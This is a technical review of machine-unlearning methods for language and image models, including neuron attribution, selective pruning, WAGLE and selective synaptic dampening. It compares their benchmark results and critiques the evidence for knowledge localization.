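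The method finds grammar neurons, so it doesn't detect only facts, but other neurons may still hold facts. Reversals may also be rare because a confident model can lose a lot of probability without changing its answer, or because it has the same information elsewhere. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites evidence that different sets of neurons can encode the same fact. Niu and colleagues' most vivid examples come from a different technique, ROME, which rewrites feed-forward weights to change a fact. After they used it to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is a good reason to doubt that such edits change knowledge, but ROME doesn't use attribution to choose where to edit, so the example doesn't test attribution.

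In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested attribution more directly. If a fact has its own neurons, every phrasing of the question should lead to the same ones. They pooled the neurons found for all paraphrases of a fact and calculated the share that appeared for more than one paraphrase. In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts fell below their threshold for consistency under all three search methods. Their averages for Dai and colleagues' method imply an overall share of about 13% in GPT-2, 11% in Llama-2-7B and 5% in Llama-3-8B, so the neurons seem to depend more on the wording in the newer models.

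Erasure had the same weakness. In Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one phrasing. For the inconsistent facts, this succeeded on 34% of the original questions but only 4% of the paraphrases. Deleting the neurons for all the phrasings together raised success on paraphrases to 40%, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. For the consistent minority, deleting the neurons for one phrasing worked about equally well on the original questions (28%) and the paraphrases (30%), with hardly any rise in perplexity. The objection therefore applies to most, but not all, of the facts they tested in Llama 3. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that trouble is likely because a model often stores more facts than it has neurons, so a single neuron has to take part in storing several.

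Attribution can also pick out neurons that matter for almost any prompt. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the method on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts. Balogh had already placed all eight in a group that adjusts predictions in general, for instance by pushing towards common words such as "the". Three of them (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the five neurons that Niu and colleagues list for masculine pronouns in the same model. A paraphrase filter can't remove neurons like these, because they score highly however the prompt is worded. BERT may have fewer of them, since Dai and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for facts with different relations.

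When Balogh set the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average and increased for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh concludes that the neurons control the output without storing facts, and that attribution does not distinguish influence from storage. The increase is odd because deleting neurons with high positive scores should make the answer less likely. It could have occurred because the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or because the neurons deleted together interacted. The result also comes from one layer of a small model, so it is weak evidence about middle layers, where other researchers have found feed-forward neurons that promote correct answers.

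The best evidence that a single neuron can carry more than wording comes from a score based on activity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons tied to a person, place or organisation. They ran varied prompts about the same entity, such as its origin or its role, and compared each neuron's activation at the name with its activation on 399 generic prompts. With z for the resulting standardised activation, the score is

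S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

so a neuron ranks highly if it responds strongly and steadily to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron for Barack Obama remained the top one for most misspellings and variants of the name. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of 200 entities, suppressing one neuron had a similarly specific effect. Yona and colleagues also replaced names in questions with a placeholder and switched on the entity's neuron there. The correct answer then appeared among the model's five most likely tokens in 63.3% of cases, against 1.8% with another entity's neuron.

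These neurons evidently respond to an identity, not just a string of letters. But a multiplier of −3 reverses a neuron's contribution, which is a stronger intervention than deleting the neuron. The effects were also weaker in the six other models. The neurons are mostly in the first six layers and affect many facts about an entity at once, so they may give access to facts stored elsewhere. Niu and colleagues are right about much of what attribution finds, but their broader claim that feed-forward neurons hold only patterns of wording looks too strong.

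### From one fact to a whole forget set

*SIMU* extends attribution to generative models and larger forget sets, building on an earlier application to BERT-like models that looked for "privacy neurons". It turns a set of questions and answers into many next-token predictions. For each one, it scales a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in three to five steps and collects the gradient of the loss, −log P, where P is the probability of the correct token. It then adds up the results over the whole forget set:

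Att = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_j β_i · ∂L_i/∂a, at a = (j/m)β_i

Here β_i is the neuron's actual activation on prediction i, L_i is the loss there, and j counts the steps. A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer. These "neurons" are the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, whereas selective pruning deletes units in the middle of the layer. A neuron that supports the correct answers lowers the loss, so the formula gives it a negative score, and choosing the highest scores would favour neurons that work against the answers. The code may correct the sign, but the published definition does not.

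*SIMU* keeps the critical neurons and fine-tunes the model to raise its loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. The fine-tuning can change all the attention layers, but in the feed-forward layers it can change only the weights of critical neurons. The main benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that the model has learned beforehand. The table compares the percentage of exactly correct answers after *SIMU* and after the same training without the restriction on the feed-forward layers.

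| Model and training | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before unlearning | 85.25 | 85.75 | 86.32 |
| Llama-2-7B, unrestricted | 10.25 | 72.25 | 82.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, critical neurons only | 20.00 | 78.00 | 82.90 |
| OLMo-1B, before unlearning | 77.50 | 78.75 | 48.71 |
| OLMo-1B, unrestricted | 22.75 | 78.00 | 38.46 |
| OLMo-1B, critical neurons only | 10.25 | 75.50 | 42.74 |

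In Llama 2, the restriction preserved more of the retain set but left twice as many forget-set answers intact. The combined scores were nearly equal, at 0.7963 with the restriction and 0.7957 without. On a second benchmark, LUME, Llama 2's combined score rose from 0.607 to 0.659 with the restriction.

It is hard to credit these gains to finding the right neurons. For TOFU, the search marked 722 of 131,072 neurons as critical in Llama 2, but 29,554 of 32,768 in OLMo, so it ruled out only about 10% of OLMo's neurons. No experiment compared the chosen neurons with a random set of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights. The edited OLMo model also did not behave as if it had never seen the material. When asked about a forgotten person's death on LUME, it answered with an endless string of 16s.

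Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score individual weights, as selective synaptic dampening does, and include the retain set in the formula. They ask how the loss on the forget set would respond to a small change in a weight if the model then readjusted to keep its loss on the retain set low. After several approximations, the score of weight i is proportional to

S_i = θ_i f_i − (1/γ) r_i f_i

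where θ_i is the weight, and f_i and r_i are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to it. The first term estimates the direct effect on the forget loss. The second corrects for the readjustment, and γ stands for the curvature of the retain loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes. Jia and colleagues rank the weights by the size of S_i, ignoring its sign, and then fine-tune only the highest-ranked ones with an existing unlearning method.

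The retain term can raise the rank of weights that matter to the retain set, whereas the denominator of a forget-retain score pushes shared neurons down the list. Suppose two weights of 0.5 both have a forget gradient of 0.02, but the retain gradient is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With γ = 10, both score about 0.01. With γ = 0.01, the first still scores 0.01 but the second scores −0.19, so it ranks far higher by magnitude. Favouring shared weights may suit fine-tuning, but it would be a poor rule for deletion. In practice, γ ranged from 10⁻⁶ for TOFU to 10⁶ for reducing toxic language, and at the upper end the retain term is close to zero.

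Jia and colleagues tried the selection with several training methods, with mostly favourable results. One was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. With NPO on TOFU, choosing weights by their score raised average performance on retained knowledge from 0.562 to 0.619, with forgetting almost unchanged at 0.96, while choosing weights at random lowered it to 0.423. With a gentler training method, however, the scored and random choices differed by less than half a percentage point on retained knowledge.

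A harder test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. NPO alone reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B-beta on the biology questions from 63.9% to 33.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 58.2% to 37.5%. NPO with the selected weights reduced biology accuracy slightly further, to 30.2%, and MMLU accuracy only to 50.3%. In a third task, the overlap between a model's completions and the Harry Potter books was 0.165 before unlearning, 0.074 after unlearning without the selection, and 0.043 with it.

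The method worked best when it selected between 80% and 95% of the weights. Its success may therefore come less from locating the unwanted knowledge than from finding the 5% to 20% of weights to leave alone. Deleting that many weights as the method selected would destroy the model.

### Choosing between activity and attribution

Activity scores take much less computation than attribution scores. A single forward pass over a text gives the activation of every neuron at every token. Attribution also needs backward passes, each of which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and integrated gradients repeat both at every step. Twenty steps therefore take about 60 times as much computation as one forward pass, or more if one treats each layer separately. At Dai and colleagues' speed, scoring all the facts in ParaRel would take about 100 hours on one graphics card. *Beyond Neural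 Incompatibility*, however, describes a score that works in a single pass without repeated gradients, and Jia and colleagues calculate gradients only at the model's actual weights. Jia and colleagues' scoring took 4.2 minutes, compared with 0.59 minutes for Wanda, a pruning score based on weights and activations. Both times are short compared with the 30 minutes of fine-tuning that followed.

Attribution tracks the probability of a specific answer, so it suits single facts. Dai and colleagues' version requires a one-word answer. A skill such as programming has no single correct answer, so one has to add up scores over thousands of tokens, as *SIMU* does. A neuron that helps with some tokens and hinders others may then score near zero. Averaging absolute activations avoids this cancellation and needs only a sample of code, but it ignores whether a neuron helps or hinders.

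The clearest advantage of the forget-retain score is that it uses the retain set. Knowledge-neuron attribution does not, and its paraphrase filter removes neurons that depend on the wording, but not neurons that other tasks also need. *SIMU* uses the retain set for training but leaves it out of its attribution formula. *CLUE* (2025) argues that earlier methods, including those that score weights, return a mixture of neurons that matter to the forget set, the retain set or both. It therefore identifies the circuits behind each dataset separately, then trains the neurons specific to the forget set only to forget, and the shared neurons to both forget and retain. Pruning could use a similar comparison by dividing each neuron's attribution on the forget set by the size of its attribution on the retain set. This would combine the selectivity of the forget-retain score with a measure of each neuron's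 effect on the answer, but it would require computing gradients on both datasets.

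## Deleting, replacing or dampening the chosen neurons

How to edit the neurons is a separate choice from how to rank them. Selective pruning deletes the highest-ranked neurons. Other methods hold them at a nonzero value or shrink individual weights.

### What deletion does to the weights

Deleting feed-forward neuron i sets w_in,i, b_in,i and w_out,i to zero. If the residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, that makes 2,048 + 1 + 2,048 = 4,097 numbers. The activation is then

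a_i = σ(0 · z + 0) = σ(0) = 0

for every input, because ReLU, GELU and Swish all turn zero into zero. The result is the same as leaving the weights alone and overwriting the activation with zero whenever the model runs, which interpretability researchers call zero ablation. The practical difference is that anyone who holds the model can switch off the overwriting, whereas the weight edit destroys the original numbers.

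Zeroing the output weights alone would silence the neuron, because it would then contribute nothing however active it is. Zeroing the input weights and bias would also be enough, because the neuron would then never be active. Zeroing the input weights but not the bias would fail, because the neuron would then fire at the constant value σ(b_in,i). Zeroing all three also prevents later fine-tuning from reviving the neuron, because they receive no gradient.

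For an attention neuron, the edit sets one row of W_v, the matching bias entry and the matching column of W_o to zero. The coordinate is then zero in every token's value vector, so any weighted average of it is zero too. Deleting a value neuron therefore has the same effect as deleting the corresponding pre-out neuron, and they differ only in which activations go into the score. The attention weights come from other matrices, so the head still attends to the same tokens as long as its input is unchanged. In the many newer models that share one value matrix among several heads, zeroing a row of W_v removes the coordinate from every head in the group, while zeroing a column of W_o removes it from only one.

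### One round or many

Selective pruning is normally iterative, with scores recomputed before each 2% cut. One-step pruning is quicker because it deletes the whole quota using scores from the intact model, but it ignores how deletions change the scores of the remaining neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.05 on code and 0.10 on general text. With ε = 0.01, its score is about 0.45, so it ranks low for deletion. If deletions in earlier layers raise its activity on code to 0.60, its score rises to about 5.5, but one-step pruning still uses the old score.

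Pochinkov and Schoots compared the two procedures on OPT-1.3B, measuring top-10 accuracy. Both procedures delete the same first 2% of neurons, so their results can differ only after that. In the early stages, one-step pruning was slightly better, though by little more than the statistical error. In the late stages, the model's accuracy on code rose again as one-step pruning deleted more neurons. Each larger one-step cut includes all the neurons in the smaller ones, so the additional neurons must have been hurting the damaged model's predictions of code. This fits Pochinkov's earlier suggestion that some neurons suppress coding.

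Pochinkov and Schoots judged iterative pruning slightly better overall and used it for their main experiments. For a small edit, however, their comparison gives little reason to score the neurons repeatedly.

### Self-repair

They recalculated the scores because of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original top answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

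When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was not retrained after the removal, so the later layers were responding only to a change in their input. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was not the cause either, because this model was trained without it.

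Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was partial and erratic. On some tokens the model even improved after losing a head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the rescaling of the residual stream just before the final prediction. This step divides the stream by a number S proportional to its size. If removing a head changes S to S′ and nothing else responds, the logit of the correct token changes by

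Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. Take a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so rescaling alone has made up more than half of the loss.

Newer models may have another way to compensate for deleted neurons. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. If a deletion weakens one layer's contribution, the next layer should therefore reverse less of it, which would offset some of the damage.

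Recalculating the scores can detect only some of this repair. It will detect a backup neuron that becomes more active on forget text. It won't detect repair by rescaling, which involves no neurons, and it may miss repair by the late feed-forward layers, because neurons that push less against an answer are probably less active and so get lower scores. It is unclear how much this matters for selective pruning. These studies examined whole layers or heads, not scattered neurons chosen for their activity on code. One-step and iterative pruning also gave nearly the same results, which suggests that recalculating the scores makes little difference for small cuts.

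### When to stop

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest using either a maximum drop in accuracy on the retain set or a minimum drop on the forget set as a stopping rule. The first doesn't guarantee any forgetting, and the second doesn't limit the damage to other skills. When removing a dangerous skill, it would make sense to set both limits in advance and treat the attempt as a failure if no round satisfies both.

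They used a rule of the first kind to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They deleted 0.5% of the attention neurons at a time until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 18.0 to 18.5, which took 13 rounds and removed 6.5% of the neurons. A rival fine-tuning method raised perplexity by the same amount, so they could compare how toxic the two models were after an equal rise in perplexity.

A forget target alone can be misleading, because more pruning does not always mean more forgetting. In OPT-1.3B, the average toxicity score fell at first but could rebound after much more pruning. Llama-2-7B could collapse abruptly, with perplexity above 100,000 and a score of zero on the MMLU exam after two rounds that each removed 0.5% of the feed-forward and attention neurons. None of the collapsed model's comments crossed the threshold for toxicity, so a rule based only on the share of toxic comments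 would have counted it as a success. A single round of 2% could have gone past the point of collapse, so it is safer to prune in small rounds, test general ability after each one and keep the last working copy.

### Values other than zero

The Llama collapse may suggest that zero is sometimes the wrong replacement value. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they deleted neurons with very large activations that interact with the model's normalization. If a neuron's activation stays near 3 on all text, later layers have learned to work with that constant contribution, and setting the neuron to zero removes the constant as well as any information the neuron carried. Rushing and Nanda also found that zeroing a head can considerably change the scale of the residual stream.

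Any other constant c is just as easy to make permanent. One deletes the neuron as before and adds its constant contribution to the layer's output bias:

b_out → b_out + c · w_out,i

A natural choice for c is the neuron's mean activation, which minimises the average squared change. But the mean can be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 1. Replacing its activation with 1 gives an average squared change of 9, compared with 10 for replacing it with 0, but it changes the activation on the 90% of tokens where it was already 0. In early tests, Pochinkov and Schoots found that adding mean activations from the retain set to the bias did not work well for attention neurons.

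Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed using the neuron's most common value instead, a method they call peak ablation. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one. In the example above, the peak is 0. They compared peak ablation with using zero, the mean and activations from random inputs, replacing the activations of randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, with half of the attention neurons replaced. ViT is an image classifier, and the last row shows the best result from any kind of random input.

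| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Random input | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

The peak did best in the two language models, but it beat zero by only three or four points. With 90% of the neurons removed, it was still slightly better than zero in Mistral and OPT but worse in RoBERTa (6.4% against 11.2%). Random inputs usually did far more damage, which supports the idea that an unsuitable value adds noise as well as removing information.

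For unlearning, a better replacement value should preserve performance on the retain set without also preserving it on the forget set. This experiment can't show whether one would, because it removed neurons at random and measured only general performance. A better value would also help less in feed-forward layers, where most activations already cluster around zero. A constant may be the wrong kind of replacement. Neuron Adjust, a method from Li and colleagues, shifts a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the forget set.

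### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, also compare importance on two datasets, but they edit single weights and usually shrink them instead of deleting them. They measure importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For weight θ_i and dataset D, this is

I_i(D) = average over D of (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)²

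where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. A weight is important if small changes to it would strongly affect the answers, in either direction. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. For a feed-forward neuron's output weight, the gradient is the neuron's activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the answer to the coordinate that the weight feeds. This importance therefore combines activity with effect, which the forget-retain score does not.

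Foster and colleagues built up their rule in three stages. Deleting every weight with any importance to the forget set would wreck the model, because most weights have some. Deleting only those whose importance to the forget set is more than α times their importance to the retain set is safer, but it treats a weight just over the threshold like one far beyond it. The final rule changes a weight only if

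I_i(forget) > α · I_i(all)

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λ · I_i(all) / I_i(forget), 1)

"All" means the full training data, and λ controls how gentle the edit is. Suppose a weight has an importance of 40 on the forget data and 2 overall, with α = 10 and λ = 1. The threshold is 10 × 2 = 20, so the rule selects the weight and multiplies it by 2/40 = 0.05, which would reduce a weight of 0.8 to 0.04. The next table keeps the overall importance at 2 and varies the importance on the forget data.

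| Importance on forget data | Selected? | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | No | 1 |
| 21 | Yes | 0.095 |
| 40 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 200 | Yes | 0.01 |

The rule is less gradual than its name suggests. A selected weight always shrinks to less than λ/α of its original size, so it loses more than 90% with these settings. Most of the difference between weights still comes from whether they pass the selection threshold.

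Using the full training data instead of the retain set lets one calculate those importances once, store them and discard the data. Foster and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the forget set is small. It could matter a great deal for a broad skill. If importance is an average over examples and the forget set makes up a tenth of the training data, a weight's importance on the forget set can be at most 10 times its overall importance, so a threshold of α = 10 would select no weights.

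The method worked well and quickly on image classifiers. It made a ResNet18 model forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, by changing only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. The process took about two minutes, including loading and testing the model, compared with 30 minutes for retraining.

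Pochinkov and Schoots later ran selective pruning on the same kind of task. They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses the model's outputs to predict whether the model was trained on the forgotten images. Results are in percent, and the "attack" columns show how often the attack classified those images as training data.

| Method | Other classes | Rocket | Attack | Other classes | Mushroom | Attack |
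|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retraining | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Deleting whole neurons preserved slightly more accuracy on the other classes, while dampening removed the mushroom class more completely. Differences this small on two classes don't show that either method is better.

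The thresholds need careful tuning. Foster and colleagues tuned them on two classes and reused them for the rest. With α = 10, forgetting the class "baby" cut ResNet18's accuracy on the other 99 classes from 76.4% to 44.1%, but with α = 20 it fell only to 73.0%. In a vision transformer, the same procedure left accuracy on lamps at 36.9%, whereas a retrained model scored zero. The test of forgetting 100 random images is weak evidence about whether dampening worked, because the attack flagged similar shares of them after dampening (72.7%), after retraining (74.2%) and before any unlearning (75.8%).

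Part of the difficulty may be that α and λ are the same in every layer. *FiCABU* (2025), which presents a design for an unlearning processor, criticises this because it can edit some layers too much and others too little. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a variant that divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer, so that layers with large gradients don't dominate the selection.

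### Dampening in language models

The results on language models are much weaker. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Gemma-2-2b-it. They tested the model on 522 WMDP questions that it had originally answered correctly with the options in every possible order. For each method, they searched over many settings and reported the one that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on selected MMLU questions. After selective synaptic dampening, the model still answered 99.44% of the biology questions correctly, only about three fewer than before.

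Under the same limit, a fine-tuning method called RMU reduced accuracy to 50%, and Muhamed and colleagues' own method reduced it to 29.64%. Their method uses a forget-retain ratio to select features from a sparse autoencoder, then sets them to a large negative value, but only when enough of a prompt's tokens activate them. This is input-dependent replacement, and it leaves the model's weights intact. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and dampening might have produced more forgetting under a looser limit. Even so, dampening's success with image classes evidently doesn't carry over automatically to knowledge in a language model.

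*FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts dampening to language models by calculating the gradients from log-perplexity instead of a classification loss, and searching over thresholds and dampening constants. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also adjusts how much it edits each weight, but doesn't shrink weights towards zero. It starts from task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It then uses gradients or Fisher information to scale that change separately for each weight, to avoid forgetting too much of the retain set.

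Dampening can also fail on very simple problems. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on every combination of a set of colours and a set of shapes. They then tested whether 20 unlearning methods, including selective synaptic dampening (α = 10, λ = 1), could remove any one combination while preserving the others. Only retraining from scratch succeeded for every combination.

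## Which layers and components to prune

Selective pruning can delete feed-forward neurons, attention neurons or whole attention heads from any layer. In most of the models that Pochinkov and Schoots tested, feed-forward neurons were the best target for removing coding ability. There is much less evidence on which layers to prune.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and heads

Pochinkov and Schoots compared targets by the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text during 50 rounds of pruning. The drops appear to be relative to the starting accuracies, so a fall from 70% to 35% would count as 50 points.

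| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa (355M) | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were clearly the better target in three of the four models. For Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI, Pochinkov and Schoots describe feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective, but in their figures, attention pruning is 0.4 points ahead, effectively a tie.

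This measure is taken at the best point in each run, however damaged the model is by then. In the largest OPT model, for example, code accuracy dropped by 80% and general accuracy by 20%, a gap of 60 points, but few people would want to use that model. Comparing the targets at a small, fixed loss of general accuracy would be a better guide to which one to prune.

Pochinkov and Schoots tested deleting whole attention heads because some researchers had suggested that the parts of a head do related work. They took the mean or median importance of each head's neurons on each dataset, and used the ratio to choose which heads to delete. They measured top-10 accuracy after 20 rounds, excluding the 50 most common tokens, so the next table is not comparable with the first.

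| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Whole heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65.6 | 37.6 | 15.1 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 65.6 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.7 | 37.4 | 18.9 |

Pruning whole attention heads worked worst in every model. OPT and Galactica have identical figures in two of the three columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Feed-forward neurons are slightly ahead in Pythia here, which may be why they are described as marginally better. Their advantage also depends heavily on the measure. In Galactica it is 10.7 points in the first table and 30.6 in the second.

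Pruning whole attention heads is imprecise. In an invented example, a head has 64 neurons, all with an importance of 0.1 on general text. On code, four of them rise to 0.6 and the other 60 stay at 0.1. Those four neurons each have a code-to-general ratio of 6, but the ratio for the head is only 1.3 using the mean and exactly 1 using the median. Deleting the head would also remove the 60 neurons that are no more important on code than on general text.

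In OPT-1.3B, deleting 2% of the feed-forward neurons per round worked slightly better than deleting the same 2% plus 0.5% of the attention neurons. In *LLM Modularity*, feed-forward pruning also worked best on this model, followed by the combination and then attention pruning alone, although the combination was slightly ahead at some stages. Pochinkov suggests there that attention does general work, such as gathering context, while feed-forward layers do more task-specific work, but he warns that this explanation is particularly likely to be wrong.

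There are still reasons to consider attention neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned only attention neurons to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, and the sudden collapse they saw in Llama-2-7B did not occur when they did not prune the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward pruning may also reach a limit. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) pruned feed-forward neurons in an image classifier to make it forget groups of classes. Pruning became much less selective as the drop in accuracy on the target group approached 80%, and they suspect that the unpruned attention layers were still supplying a strong signal.

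### Changing the coordinates of attention

Attention neurons may be harder to separate because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. There is no nonlinearity between a head's value matrix W_v and its output matrix W_o, so for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_v with M W_v and W_o with W_o M⁻¹ changes the neurons but not the head's output. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons in this way would generally change the output.

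The choice of coordinates can hide a perfect separation between code and general text. Suppose two attention neurons have activations of (3, 3) on every code token and (3, −3) on every token of general text. Both neurons have a mean absolute activation of 3 on both datasets, so both have a ratio of 1. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the activations to (4.2, 0) on code and (0, −4.2) on general text, so that one neuron responds only to code and the other only to general text.

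Pochinkov and Schoots looked for better coordinates with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. They decomposed the product of the two matrices and rebuilt each head from the result:

W_o W_v = U S Vᵀ, with new W_v = √S Vᵀ and new W_o = U √S

The rebuilt OPT-1.3B performed almost identically to the original before pruning, with 70.456% accuracy on code instead of 70.457%. But pruning it was no more selective than pruning the original, and may have been slightly less so.

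*LLM Modularity* offers two possible reasons why SVD failed. Training may already align a head's computations with its neurons, or SVD may be unreliable here because noise easily disturbs directions of nearly equal strength. A simpler reason is that SVD uses only the weights, so it finds the directions that the head amplifies strongly, which may not be the directions along which code and general text differ. Better coordinates may still exist, and a method that used activations from both datasets might find them.

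### The dropout hypothesis

Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that Pythia, the only model without a feed-forward advantage, was also the only one trained without dropout. They had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because randomly disabling neurons during training should favour redundancy. Their results suggested the opposite, so they proposed that dropout makes neurons more task-specific, and that adding it to attention neurons might make those more task-specific too.

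The comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout, because the models differ in several other ways. The last column of this table is the feed-forward result minus the attention result from the first table.

| Model | Dropout | Activation function | Biases | Feed-forward advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | ReLU | Yes | 31.2 |
| RoBERTa (355M) | 0.1 | GELU | Yes | 16.8 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | GELU | No | 10.7 |
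| Pythia-1.4B | None | GELU | Yes | −0.4 |

The models were also trained on different data (Galactica, for example, is a model for science), and RoBERTa was trained on a different task. Three models with the same dropout rate differ by up to 20.5 points, while Galactica and Pythia differ by only 11.1, so something other than dropout must have a large effect. *LLM Modularity* suggests that biases or ReLU may explain why a few neurons in OPT stand out so sharply. Biases alone can't explain the pattern either, because Pythia has them and Galactica doesn't.

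The hypothesis also fits only part of the Pythia result. Compared with Galactica, Pythia's feed-forward score is 6.2 points lower and its attention score is 4.9 points higher. Dropout in the feed-forward layers might explain the lower feed-forward score, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher attention score. But on the measure used for heads, almost all of the change is in the feed-forward score, which fits the hypothesis better.

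The theoretical evidence is mixed. Pochinkov and Schoots cite Pona's *Superposition and Dropout* (2023). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Pona trained tiny networks to compress features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Without dropout, a network with two neurons in that layer could represent five features if few of them occurred at once. With dropout, it never represented all five, and the features it kept aligned with individual neurons. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* examines this alignment in the same kind of toy network.

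Pona's tentative explanation is that a feature spread over n neurons escapes dropout intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, that is 90% for one neuron but only 35% for ten, so it is safer to concentrate a feature in one neuron. This assumes that the network needs all ten neurons. If any one of several copies is enough, spreading is safer, because dropout removes a single copy 10% of the time but both of two copies only 1%. Marshall and Kirchner argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) that a redundant code, in which neurons respond to many inputs, can recover from dropout, whereas a code with one feature per neuron loses information.

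Experiments on small networks give mixed evidence about dropout. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod et al., 2020) found that dropout made image classifiers easier to divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found no such benefit when dropout prevented a network from memorizing its data. Both studies measured connections, not whether a group served a particular task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. The proposed reason is that each feature took up several neurons, which left room for fewer features. If that is right, dropout can reduce superposition while making each feature harder to delete.

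Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) ran the most relevant controlled test in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained versions of BERT and Pythia with and without dropout, then tried to edit the knowledge stored in them. The models without dropout were easier to edit with MEND, which uses gradients to change the weights, and equally easy to edit with ReFT, which changes internal representations. They suggest that dropout makes knowledge less localized, while the specialization hypothesis would predict the opposite. This evidence deserves more weight than a comparison of four unrelated models, although a model that is easy to edit may not be easy to prune. Running selective pruning on matched pairs like theirs would test the hypothesis directly.

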